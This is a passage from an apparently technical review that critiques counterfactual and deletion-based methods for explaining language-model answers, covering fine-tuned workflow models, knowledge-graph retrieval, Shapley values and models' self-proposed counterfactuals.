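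The random deletions in the workflow experiment partly meet this objection, since they show what happens when a similar amount is missing, but they also remove information. A neutral edit would keep every fact and either reorder the triples or reword the template. Deleting three tools and their links changes much of a short prompt, so the neutral edit should change a similar share of the text. For one of the medical questions, Yang and colleagues found that the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the share of tokens altered by paraphrasing rose from 5 to 60 per cent.

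### Attention as a rival explanation

A language model has many attention heads, each of which assigns weights that set how much every token draws on the tokens before it. For each token, the weights in a head add up to 1. Some researchers read high weights as a sign of importance, and Wang and colleagues tested this by averaging the weights on the names of the deleted tools. The average was 0.0015 for both Scallop and SAMtools and 0.001 for Gffcompare. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention weights do not identify the parts of the graph that matter most.

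These weights are less surprising than they look, because much of a model's attention goes to the first token, usually a marker with no meaning of its own. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that about 46 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention on average. DeepSeek trained the base model from this Llama model.

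Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens, and 46 per cent of heads put 0.8 of their attention on the first token while the other heads put none there. Each of the remaining 499 tokens would then get an average weight of (0.46 × 0.2 + 0.54 × 1)/499, or 0.0013. Scallop's weight of 0.0015 would be slightly above that average, so it is low only in comparison with the weights of other words in the same prompt.

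An average over all heads can also hide the few that matter. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in another model, Gemma 7B, that attends to the first token by default but switches sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. A head that responded in the same way to the names of assembly tools would barely change an average over a thousand heads.

The paper's argument against attention is also partly circular. It treats the three tools as important because the search deleted them, but the search chose them without running the model. Running the model is how to test which signal is right, and the results favour attention. Deleting high-attention nodes left the fine-tuned model with a similarity of 1/7, while deleting low-attention nodes left it with 2/5. The base model scored 2/5 in both cases.

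This result again rests on one answer per graph, so it doesn't show that attention works as a method after all. The comparison between the learned deletion and the high-attention one is also weak because the two graphs may differ by only one tool. Both deletions removed the same number of tools, at least three of the four, and any two sets of three tools chosen from four share at least two.

Changes in attention are more relevant to explaining fine-tuning than attention levels. For a model that processes a query and a document, *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) subtracts each head's attention before fine-tuning from its attention afterwards. Attention between the query and the document rose in layers 8 to 22, while attention to matching words mostly fell from layer 11 onwards. Averaging over all layers would have obscured these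 changes.

### Adapter shifts

Wang and colleagues also looked for the tools inside the adapter itself. They took the embedding of a tool's name, which is the list of 4,096 numbers that represents it when it enters the model, and multiplied it by the two adapter matrices:

$$\Delta = B A e, \qquad \lVert \Delta \rVert = \sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \dots}$$

Matrix $A$ reduces the embedding $e$ to 8 numbers, and $B$ expands these back to 4,096. The length of the resulting vector, called the adapter shift, measures how far fine-tuning moves the output of one weight matrix, the query matrix, when the input is that word alone.

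Scallop had the largest shift, at 0.0102, followed by Gffcompare at 0.0041 and SAMtools at 0.0031. Wang and colleagues note that the training data centred on Scallop workflows, so the result is reasonable evidence that the measure detects some effect of the training. They go further and take a large shift as a sign that the fine-tuned model depends on the tool.

That inference has several gaps. Only the first layer works on embeddings, and the model rescales them first. A deeper layer receives the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, including information from the rest of the prompt. By layer 20, the numbers at the position of "Scallop" may reflect that it follows SAMtools in a workflow, and the adapter's effect on them can be quite different from its effect on the word's embedding alone.

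The query matrix is also an odd choice to examine, because it only helps determine which earlier tokens each token attends to. For "Scallop" to affect the answer, later tokens must attend to it and receive information from it, which also depends on the key, value and output matrices. The adapter changes those three matrices too, and they account for 69 per cent of its trained parameters.

The shift also grows with the length of the embedding. For an invented embedding $e$ = (3, 4), with $A$ = (0.1, 0.2) and $B$ = (0.5, 0), the product $Ae$ is 1.1 and the shift has length 0.55. Doubling the embedding to (6, 8) doubles the shift to 1.1, though the adapter is the same. Running the same calculation on words unrelated to bioinformatics would show how large a shift is normal.

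The appendix allows a rough test of this inference. Both models name Scallop on the same seven reduced graphs and leave it out on the same four. If fine-tuning had made the model depend on Scallop in a new way, the two models should differ in when they name it. So although Scallop has by far the largest shift, fine-tuning made no visible difference to whether it appears in the answers. Fine-tuning may still have caused a subtler change, such as making the model more certain of Scallop when it names it.

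The agreement between the deletions and the shifts is weak evidence. Even if HISAT2, the only tool kept from the original answer, had the smallest shift of the four, this result would occur by chance one time in four.

Other methods compare the two models while they process real text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the base model's internal values from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random text, and the difference often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for each possible next token over many contexts, then ranks the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. It could show whether fine-tuning the workflow model raised the score of "StringTie" everywhere or only when an assembler is missing. Both methods describe what a model learned from fine-tuning in general,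 but they don't explain a particular answer.

### A larger comparison of base and tuned models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the workflow experiment. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) made the closest larger comparison in *Rewired or Gated?*. They gave the same edited prompts to three base models and to versions that the makers had tuned to follow instructions, and each model answered between 764 and 870 prompts. Unlike the workflow experiment, theirs used no knowledge graph, tested general tuning rather than tuning for one field, and inserted a false fact into the prompts instead of deleting a true one.

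Each prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for example by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The researchers counted how often the model's answers agreed with the false statement. They phrased each falsehood in two ways, as a single sentence and as a short passage with supporting details, such as an invented NBA career for Messi.

| Model | Bare sentence, base | Bare sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
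|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 65% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% | 37% | 100% | 99% |

Tuning made the models trust their prompts less, but the passages show that this holds mainly for short, unsupported statements. Testing only bare sentences would have missed this limit, which is a good reason not to generalise from one reduced graph. A list of triples is more like the bare sentences than the passages, so a tuned model might rely on its memory when it reads one. The fine-tuned workflow model's many additions are consistent with this, but its graph had missing facts rather than false ones.

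Pandere and colleagues also tested attention heads by disabling them. When they disabled the five heads that did most to make a model follow the prompt, the rate at which base models went along with the falsehood fell by 31 to 83 percentage points. Disabling five random heads in the later layers made almost no difference. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning. Disabling heads provides much better evidence than a low average weight, because it shows how the answer changes without them.

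Comparing results on edited and original inputs can also reveal side effects of fine-tuning. *SegSub* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning on edited examples. The fine-tuned models did better on edited inputs, but their accuracy on the original inputs became extremely low for questions built around conflicting sources. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports a related problem in a small model trained on artificial facts. Fine-tuning taught the model to use information in the prompt, but not to ignore that information when it was irrelevant.

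### From one case to a test

Wang and colleagues claim that LoRA adapters encode structural biases, and that small changes to a graph can reveal them. The best evidence is that the two models gave identical answers to the full graph and differed only when part of it was missing, so an ordinary test would have found no difference. The learned deletion also produced the lowest similarity of any deletion for the fine-tuned model, and they argue that it left a more coherent graph than the random deletions, many of which broke the graph into disconnected pieces.

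The first part of that case is persuasive, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the *choice* of deleted tools explains anything, since random deletions exposed nearly as large a difference. The deletion did change the fine-tuned model's answer, so it is a valid counterfactual, at least for the one run. Nobody tried removing one tool at a time, so we don't know whether it is minimal.

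Repeating the runs to collect twenty answers from each model to each of the twelve graphs would take 80 minutes at ten seconds an answer. A share near one half would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, small enough to tell whether the long lists are typical of the learned deletion or appear a third of the time on any damaged graph. Because the model's weights are available, researchers could also record the probability it gives to "Scallop" at the relevant point, which would reveal changes too small to alter the list.

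The fine-tuning data centred on Scallop, so the model may treat this pipeline differently from others. Testing more workflows, including some that appeared in the training examples and some that did not, would help distinguish a general tendency to fill gaps from recall of particular chains.

A search that runs both models could look directly for what fine-tuning changed. It would seek the smallest deletion that alters the fine-tuned model's answer and leaves the base model's alone:

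$$f_{\text{ft}}(G_c) \neq f_{\text{ft}}(G) \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\text{base}}(G_c) = f_{\text{base}}(G)$$

The deletion that Wang and colleagues found does not meet this condition, because the base model's answer changed too. With twenty answers from each model, the search of all 78 small deletions described earlier would take just under nine hours. Some would seem to meet the condition by chance, so the researchers would have to run the best candidates again and judge them only on the new answers.

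## Removing retrieved facts to see which ones an answer depends on

CFFTLLMExplainer chooses its deletions without running the language model, but several methods for explaining retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) run the model after every deletion. In these RAG systems, a program finds the part of a knowledge graph relevant to a question and adds it to the prompt, and the language model then answers. To explain an answer, the method deletes one of the retrieved facts and asks the question again. If the answer changes, it depended on that fact, at least in that run.

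Nearly all the models tested in this work were general ones that had not been fine-tuned for the task. A model that has learned the graph's facts through fine-tuning may react differently when one of them is removed from the prompt.

### Three deletions from one medical question

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract triples from medical articles and build a graph of 53,411 nodes and 133,287 edges. For each exam question, it picks out the medical terms, finds the shortest path between them in the graph and turns that path into a paragraph for the prompt. It then removes one node, edge or triple at a time.

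One question describes a baby born without kidneys. This led to too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which in turn left the lungs underdeveloped (pulmonary hypoplasia). The model has to classify the condition as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The program retrieved two triples about persistent pulmonary hypertension, which is lasting high blood pressure in a newborn's lungs:

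- (pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, persistent pulmonary hypertension)
- (persistent pulmonary hypertension, has risk factor, oligohydramnios)

| Removed from the path | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| nothing | an association |
| the node "persistent pulmonary hypertension" | a sequence |
| the relation "has risk factor" | a sequence |
| the whole triple ending in oligohydramnios | an association |

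The correct answer is "a sequence", the medical term for a chain in which one defect causes the next. An association is a group of defects that occur together more often than expected by chance, with no known common cause. So the model answered wrongly with the full path and correctly when part of it was missing. A path of risk factors may have made the model more likely to answer "association".

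Balanos and colleagues don't mention which option is correct. Their explanation for users describes pulmonary hypertension as "the most important condition for answering the question". A doctor would take this to mean that the condition supports the answer, when it may have led the model to a wrong answer.

Retrieved text can easily override what a model has learned. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on passages containing a planted wrong answer. When the models answered at all, they repeated the planted answer in 60 per cent of cases and answered from memory instead in 4 per cent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier study of six models, in which even an unrelated passage stopped the models from using what they had learned in over 60 per cent of cases. Deleting a fact can therefore bring back an answer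 that the model had already learned. An explanation based on deletions should report whether each answer was right, since a changed answer alone doesn't show whether the fact helped or hurt.

### Counts that may not be flip rates

Balanos and colleagues ran the same deletions on questions from two exam collections:

| Collection | Examples | Nodes | Edges | Whole triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 128 | 41 | 30 | 57 |
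| MMLU | 37 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

The numbers 41, 30 and 57 add up to exactly 128, and 6, 8 and 23 add up to exactly 37. Separate flip counts would be unlikely to do that twice. The numbers are probably shares, either of all the changed answers or of the examples, sorted by the type of deletion that had the most effect. If so, 57 out of 128 is not a flip rate of 45 per cent. Whole triples could have the largest share whether deleting them changed 90 per cent of answers or 9 per cent, so the validity of these deletions is unknown.

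Balanos and colleagues also ranked the edges in each path by how many shortest paths in the whole graph run through them, and found that the influential edges tended to rank highest or lowest. This may follow from the length of the paths, since in a path with two edges, like the one above, every edge ranks either highest or lowest.

The method needs only about 20 runs of the model per question. Balanos and colleagues compared it with RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes pieces of the retrieved text instead of parts of a graph. RAG-Ex needed 61 to 65 runs when it removed five tokens at a time.

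### Measuring how far the answer moves

In *XGRAG*, Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026) work with free-text answers to questions about stories and encyclopedia topics, rather than multiple-choice answers, which either change or stay the same. They tested five general models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and used the same models to build the graphs from the texts.

The program first merges duplicate entities. If a graph has separate nodes for "Gold Watch" and "Watch", deleting either one leaves the other in the prompt, so neither seems to affect the answer. The program links two nodes when they have the same type and their names have similar embeddings, then merges each linked group into one node. This can merge different people, because a "Watson" node could link "Dr. Watson" to "Mrs. Watson" and put all three in one group.

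The program then makes one of three kinds of change. It removes a node with all its edges, removes a single edge, or replaces the name of a node with a synonym. If $a_0$ is the original answer and $a_p$ is the answer after changing part $p$, the importance of that part is

$$\text{Imp}(p) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_p)$$

where "sim" is the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings. The program divides every score by the largest one for that question and labels a part important if the result exceeds 0.5.

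That division can make a part seem important even when deleting it barely affects the answer. Suppose three deletions slightly change the wording but not the meaning, and score 0.02, 0.008 and 0.004. After the division they score 1, 0.4 and 0.2, so the program labels one part important. The same happens for every question where at least one deletion changes the wording. The general definition of a counterfactual for free text avoids this by requiring a minimum change, $\delta$.

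Li and colleagues treat synonyms as a third way of finding important parts, and on one story it was the least successful of the three. Synonyms could instead have served as a neutral control, like the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used.

### A test that rewards resemblance

Li and colleagues report that their method improves on RAG-Ex's F1 score by 14.81 per cent. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged parts that are relevant with the share of relevant parts that the method flags. The table also gives the overlap between the tenth of parts that a method ranks highest and the tenth that are most relevant.

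| Method | Removes | F1 | Overlap in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex | words | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| RAG-Ex | sentences | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| XGRAG | nodes | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| XGRAG | edges | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The 14.81 per cent gain is relative, and the absolute gain, from 0.54 to 0.62, is 0.08. Removing edges scored slightly below removing words. Li and colleagues write that their method does better on every measure when nodes are compared with words and edges with sentences, but sentences had a larger overlap than edges in the top tenth.

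The more serious problem is what counts as relevant. Li and colleagues call a node or edge relevant if its embedding is similar enough to that of the answer, whether or not the model used it. Suppose someone asks the hospital's system which painkiller a patient should avoid, and it answers "aspirin" after retrieving three triples:

| Triple | Resembles "aspirin"? | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|
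| (patient, takes, warfarin) | no | yes |
| (warfarin, interacts with, aspirin) | yes | yes |
| (aspirin, is a, painkiller) | yes | perhaps not, if the model already knows this |

Li and colleagues define a triple's relevance by its similarity to the answer, so a method that correctly flags the patient's warfarin is marked wrong. A high F1 is not evidence of faithfulness, because a program that ranked the triples by this similarity would get a perfect score without ever running the model.

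The paper's example has the same problem. The question asks what material Della's gift to Jim is made of in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", and the system answers "Gold watch". Deleting the node "Della" changed the answer most, followed by deleting "Gold Watch". Li and colleagues consider "Gold Watch" the most relevant node, as their definition implies. But in the story, Della buys Jim a platinum chain, and he already owns the gold watch. The method therefore gets credit on the relevance test for identifying the source of a wrong answer, even though it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

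The test may also give high scores to crude graphs. Li and colleagues varied how similar two names must be before merging them. F1 was highest, at about 0.83, with thresholds between 0 and 0.3, which probably merge most entities of the same type. They chose a threshold of 0.7 because it gave better rankings. On the story of Goldilocks, merging at that threshold raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.71 for one model.

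Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may introduce bias, and they suggest using relevance labels from people. These labels would identify the facts a person needs for the answer, which may differ from the facts the model used. Benchmarks with known effects come closer to measuring faithfulness.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, delete random groups of triples instead of one part at a time. Their program makes 20 damaged versions of the graph, gets an answer to each from GPT-3.5-turbo and measures how similar it is to the original answer. It then fits a linear model, which in simplified form is

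$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \dots + \beta_k z_k$$

Here $S$ is the similarity of the answers, and $z_j$ is 1 if triple $j$ stayed in the graph and 0 if the program deleted it. A large coefficient $\beta_j$ means answers tended to stay close to the original when triple $j$ was present.

As printed, the formula for the fit weights each damaged graph by $\exp(-C^2/\sigma^2)$, where $C$ is its similarity to the original graph. This gives less similar graphs more weight, whereas methods of this kind normally favour the versions closest to the original. The code may use a distance for $C$ instead.

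The researchers tested ten questions about diabetes and marked which nodes the explanation should highlight. They measured AUC, the chance that a marked node gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the model always chose the most likely next word, the average AUC was 0.878, with six questions scoring perfectly and two at the level of guessing. One of those two was about which lifestyle changes prevent a form of diabetes in newborns, which a graph of molecular and disease associations may not cover. When the model chose words more randomly, the average was 0.744.

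The linear model fits the 20 answers almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and squared errors of around $10^{-31}$, which is at the limit of a computer's arithmetic. This is most likely because the model had at least as many coefficients as answers. With 19 or more triples plus the constant $\beta_0$, it could fit any 20 numbers exactly. A better test would fit the model to some deletions and use it to predict the effects of others.

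Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score, the correlation between AUC and the language model's accuracy on outside benchmarks. The text gives it as 0.933 and 0.070 for the two settings, but the accompanying table gives 0.976 and 0.846. The score doesn't measure whether the highlighted triples affected the answers, because a model can be accurate for reasons missing from the explanation.

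### Two facts that each suffice

Suppose the hospital's system answers "yes" when asked whether a patient takes a blood thinner, and the prompt contains these triples:

- (patient, takes, warfarin)
- (patient, attends, anticoagulation clinic)

The warfarin triple and the clinic triple are each enough for the answer "yes". A program that deletes one triple at a time gets the same answer both times, so it reports that neither fact mattered, although deleting both would change the answer. Merging duplicates does not help, because the triples are different facts that support the same conclusion.

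Random group deletions can detect the dependence, because some of them remove both triples. But the coefficients do not show what kind of dependence it is. Compare this case with one in which the model needs both facts, writing 1 for "yes" and 0 for any other answer:

| Triples in the prompt | Either fact suffices | Both facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 |
| only one | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

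If every combination is equally common, each fact gets a coefficient of 0.5 in both columns. But a nurse who learns that the warfarin entry is wrong should keep the answer in one case and discard it in the other.

Shapley values have the same limitation. A fact's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that fact is added, taken over every possible order of adding the facts. If either of two facts suffices, the first one added makes the whole difference, and if both are needed, the last one does. Each fact averages 0.5 in both cases. The model also has to answer once for every subset of the facts, which means 1,024 times for ten triples. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Shapley values for retrieved documents and notes that they are practical only for small numbers of documents. It adds that its calculation treats documents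 as independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by splitting an answer into key points and having a language model score how well each source supports each point. The best source determines the score for a point, so two equally good sources share the credit. But the method never removes a source and generates the answer again, so it measures how well each source supports the answer rather than how much the model depended on it.

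Deleting facts in pairs as well as singly distinguishes the two cases. The pair "warfarin, clinic" is then the explanation as Fernández-Loría and colleagues define it, because deleting both facts changes the answer and deleting only one does not. For the 21 nodes that Li and colleagues retrieved about Della's gift, this would take 21 runs for single nodes and 210 for pairs. The search would still miss cases where any one of three facts is enough to produce the answer.

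### When the weights hold a copy

A fine-tuned model may have stored a fact in its weights, and deleting the fact from the prompt doesn't remove it from there. If the hospital's model learned during fine-tuning that warfarin interacts with aspirin, it may still warn against aspirin after a program deletes that triple from the prompt. Wang and colleagues' workflow model may also retain facts that are deleted from its prompt.

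*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) states that a deletion test is valid only if one can rebuild the model's memory from what remains. This is easy for a prompt, because a program can leave out one line. For an adapter, it means retraining without the triple, which might be practical for one suspicious fact but not for every fact in a large graph. Even then, the base model may already contain the fact.

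The paper compares the probability of an answer with and without the evidence, which is a more sensitive measure than checking whether the answer changes. If deleting the triple lowers the probability of "avoid aspirin" from 99 to 80 per cent, the answer stays the same, but the triple contributed log₂(0.99/0.80), or about 0.31 bits. In a fact-checking test, a score based on this comparison separated sufficient from insufficient evidence with an AUC of 0.91 for both models tested.

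It also helps to ask the question without any retrieved facts. *MGAL* (2026) did this for questions about long documents, and the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 0.73 to 0.31. Some of the remaining correct answers concerned well-known public facts. If a model can answer without the documents, deleting a sentence from them may not change its answer.

The wording of the prompt can distort this comparison. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six commercial models 125 questions based on Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Answers were scored by F1, which here measures how closely their words match the correct answer. With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 when free to use their own knowledge and 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts. Canedo first gave the strict instruction only when the prompt contained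 facts, and the graph seemed to make answers worse on three- and four-step questions. With the same instruction in both conditions, the graph helped on three-step questions, and the four-step result was inconclusive.

The same choice applies to deletion tests. Li and colleagues instruct their models not to include information from outside the graph. A model that follows this instruction may answer "I don't know" after a fact is deleted, even if it learned that fact in training, so the changed answer reflects the instruction rather than a gap in what the model learned. Without the instruction, the model may give the same answer from its training, which can hide the original answer's dependence on the retrieved fact. Running the test with and without the instruction would help separate these effects.

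### Altering the whole graph

If models answer from the graph, then severely damaging it should make their answers much worse. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They used models they had trained for the task, which makes the experiment more relevant to fine-tuning than most. Each model combines BERT, an early language model, with a separate network that reads part of ConceptNet. After training, the researchers froze the models and either altered every edge in the graph or deleted all but ten edges.

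The table gives the accuracy of one of these models, MHGRN, on two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Graph | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Relations replaced by unlikely ones | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| Relations replaced by a program trained to keep accuracy high | 67.7% | 55.5% |
| No graph (BERT alone) | 62.0% | 53.4% |

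Accuracy on OpenBookQA hardly changed when the graph was almost empty. On CommonsenseQA, both simple alterations eliminated the graph's benefit, while the trained program preserved about half of it. The common claim that these models don't use their graphs therefore holds for OpenBookQA but not for CommonsenseQA.

A further test helps explain the OpenBookQA result. When the researchers replaced the graph network's output with zeros, the model still scored 66.4 per cent, compared with 62.0 for BERT alone. So 4.4 of the 6 points that the graph seemed to add did not depend on its information. Training with the extra network may have changed how the rest of the model worked.

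Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change. If an alteration corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, accuracy is unchanged, although all twenty answers depended on the graph. Explaining a single answer therefore requires comparing that answer before and after the alteration.

Canedo altered the graphs given to newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of which were fine-tuned for the task. Each prompt contained 50 triples, some on the path to the answer and the rest about related things. Replacing the triples off the path with triples from an unrelated question changed F1 by only 0.003. Replacing all 50 lowered F1 from 0.627 to 0.231 when the models could use their own knowledge.

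With the wrong triples, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others, so most of the remaining score came from memory. A model fine-tuned on a graph would be able to answer more questions from memory, so deleting facts from its prompt would reveal less about where its answers come from.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, raise an objection to all tests of this kind. A model trained on complete texts has not learned how to handle texts with parts missing. Its response may depend on accidents such as its random initial weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

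The medical question may support this objection, though one question can't settle it. Removing pulmonary hypertension from the path left two broken statements, "pulmonary hypoplasia is risk factor for" and "has risk factor oligohydramnios". Removing only the relation also left a gap. Both deletions changed the answer, but removing the whole triple left a complete statement and did not change the answer. Deleting whole triples may therefore avoid this problem, since a list with one fact fewer is still an ordinary list of facts.

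Hase and colleagues concede that, for a fixed model, deleting a triple is what causes any change in the answer, because nothing else has changed. The statement "without this triple, the model would have answered differently" is then true, however strange the shortened prompt looks. But the model may not have learned to treat the triple as evidence.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem. One is to fill each gap with likely words and average the results. Another is to retrain the model after each removal, but this evaluates large sets of explanations rather than a single one. A third is to train a separate model for the test, but that model may not behave like the one being explained.

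Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. The two best methods replaced the words with BERT's special mask token or stopped the model from attending to them. Accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower when the words were cut out entirely, as they are when deleted from a prompt. Averaging over likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Their own remedy is to add, for every training example, a copy that keeps between 5 and 50 per cent of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how important individual words appeared. On a set of yes-or-no questions, deleting the words that a random search had picked out lowered the model's confidence by 56 points after ordinary training and by 32 after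 the new training. Unfamiliar inputs may account for much of the difference, although the retrained model had also learned to predict from fewer words.

That second effect makes the remedy risky for models fine-tuned on a graph. If Wang and colleagues had trained their workflow model on incomplete graphs with the original answers, it would have learned to name Scallop whether or not Scallop was in the prompt, so deleting the tool would show nothing. The training answers would have to change with the graph, so that the answer for a graph without an assembler is a different workflow or a statement that no workflow exists.

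An option that takes less work is to replace a triple with an irrelevant one instead of deleting it, so that the prompt keeps its length and form. Canedo's results suggest that irrelevant triples do little harm to models not fine-tuned for the task. The workflow model often added tools that its graph did not contain, so a researcher would first have to check that it also ignores irrelevant triples.

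## Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Deleting retrieved facts one at a time can take dozens of runs per question. Asking the model what would have changed its answer takes two runs after the original answer, one to produce the counterfactual and one to check it, and requires no graph or access to the model's weights. If a model labels a nurse's note *urgent*, for example, she could ask it to rewrite the note so that it would have answered *not urgent*. If the model replaces "chest pain" with "knee pain", she pastes the new note into a fresh conversation and checks the label.

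The drawback is that the rewritten note is a guess. The model writes it from what it has learned about patients and notes, without first being run on the new version. Researchers have tested such guesses mostly on general models, and always without a knowledge graph.

### Tables small enough to check completely

Minimality is hard to measure in ordinary text because nobody knows which possible edit is the smallest that changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by building three tables, each containing every combination of a few features.

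| Question for the model | Features | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | age, education | 80 × 24 = 1,920 |
| Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 20 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 11 × 2 × 8 × 11 = 1,936 |

A program turned all 5,456 rows into short texts, and seven models each labelled every one. The labels give a complete map of where each model's answer changes. When a model later proposed a changed row, the researchers looked up the label it had given that row. They could also compare all the rows to find the nearest one with the opposite label. The labels don't have to be right about real incomes or houses, because the aim is to explain the model.

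They measured closeness by Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and takes the average:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are two rows and $p$ is the number of features. Suppose a model predicts an income below $50,000 for a 30-year-old with a high school diploma and gives a 45-year-old with a master's degree as the counterfactual. The ages differ by 15 years out of a possible 79, and the education levels by 6 steps out of 23. The distance is ½ × (15/79 + 6/23), or 0.23.

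The map might show that the nearest person the model puts above $50,000 is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree, at a distance of ½ × (0 + 5/23), or 0.11, from the original. The model's proposal is 0.23 away, so its excess distance is 0.23 − 0.11, or 0.12. An excess of 0 would mean that the model had found a nearest counterfactual. Without the map, one couldn't tell whether 0.23 was the shortest possible distance or twice as far as necessary.

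Gower's distance also gives some odd results. Among the heart patients, changing the sex adds 0.25 to the distance, the same as changing the age from 30 to 80. Moving from nursery school to kindergarten counts as much as moving from a bachelor's to a master's degree. As with steps in a concept hierarchy, the distance depends on how finely someone divided the categories.

### Valid or small, but rarely both

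Mayne and colleagues gave each model two versions of the request. One asked it to revise the data so that its answer would change, without mentioning the size of the revision. The other asked for the smallest change that would work and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. Both listed the permitted values of every feature. These are the averages for the seven models:

| Table | Any change: valid | Any change: excess distance | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess distance |
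|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

When there was no limit on how much they could change, the models nearly always flipped their own answer but changed far more than they needed to. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, with excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three tables. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, 46 per cent of the time it proposed the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A seller can't learn from this how much space or how many bathrooms would have been enough.

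When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, so the answer stayed the same. Validity for o3 fell to 50, 40 and 32 per cent. Across all models and tables, the share of proposals that were an exact nearest counterfactual rose only from 2.89 to 14.9 per cent, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any table.

The low excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look because they average only the valid proposals. A small edit is valid when the original row is already next to the boundary, and it can hardly overshoot from there. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show how far short the other proposals fell.

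The trade-off persisted at a temperature of 1, and across twenty wordings of each request with Llama 3.3 70B. It also appeared with three other distance measures. That comparison is supposed to use house prices, but its row for Gower's distance repeats the model's figures for income, so it is unclear which table the other rows describe.

### Knowing the distance but not the boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models have a stable boundary to find by writing 50 versions of the income question and mapping Llama 3.3 70B's answers to each. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 per cent of the failed proposals failed under all 50 versions.

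Poor arithmetic explains some failures, but not those of the strongest models. The researchers showed each model a house and asked which of four others was closest to it by Gower's distance. The four models that don't reason at length before answering were right 58 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The three reasoning models were right at least 98 per cent of the time, but still could not reliably find valid, minimal counterfactuals.

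The more likely cause is that the models don't work out how they themselves would answer. Mayne and colleagues examined 30 chains of reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found no explicit attempt to work this out. The model relied on general knowledge, for example that more bathrooms usually raise the price, and often wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another system.

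They then told the model to predict its own answer to at least five candidates and to adjust each candidate accordingly. Validity on house prices rose from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, while excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. In one example, the model considered cutting a 10,000-square-foot house by 500 square feet, wrote that this "might be enough", and then predicted that its answer would change. The model made the predictions as instructed, but they were often wrong.

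Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. Training specifically for this could in principle teach a model to do it, but they leave open whether that would work.

### Keeping the first answer out of view

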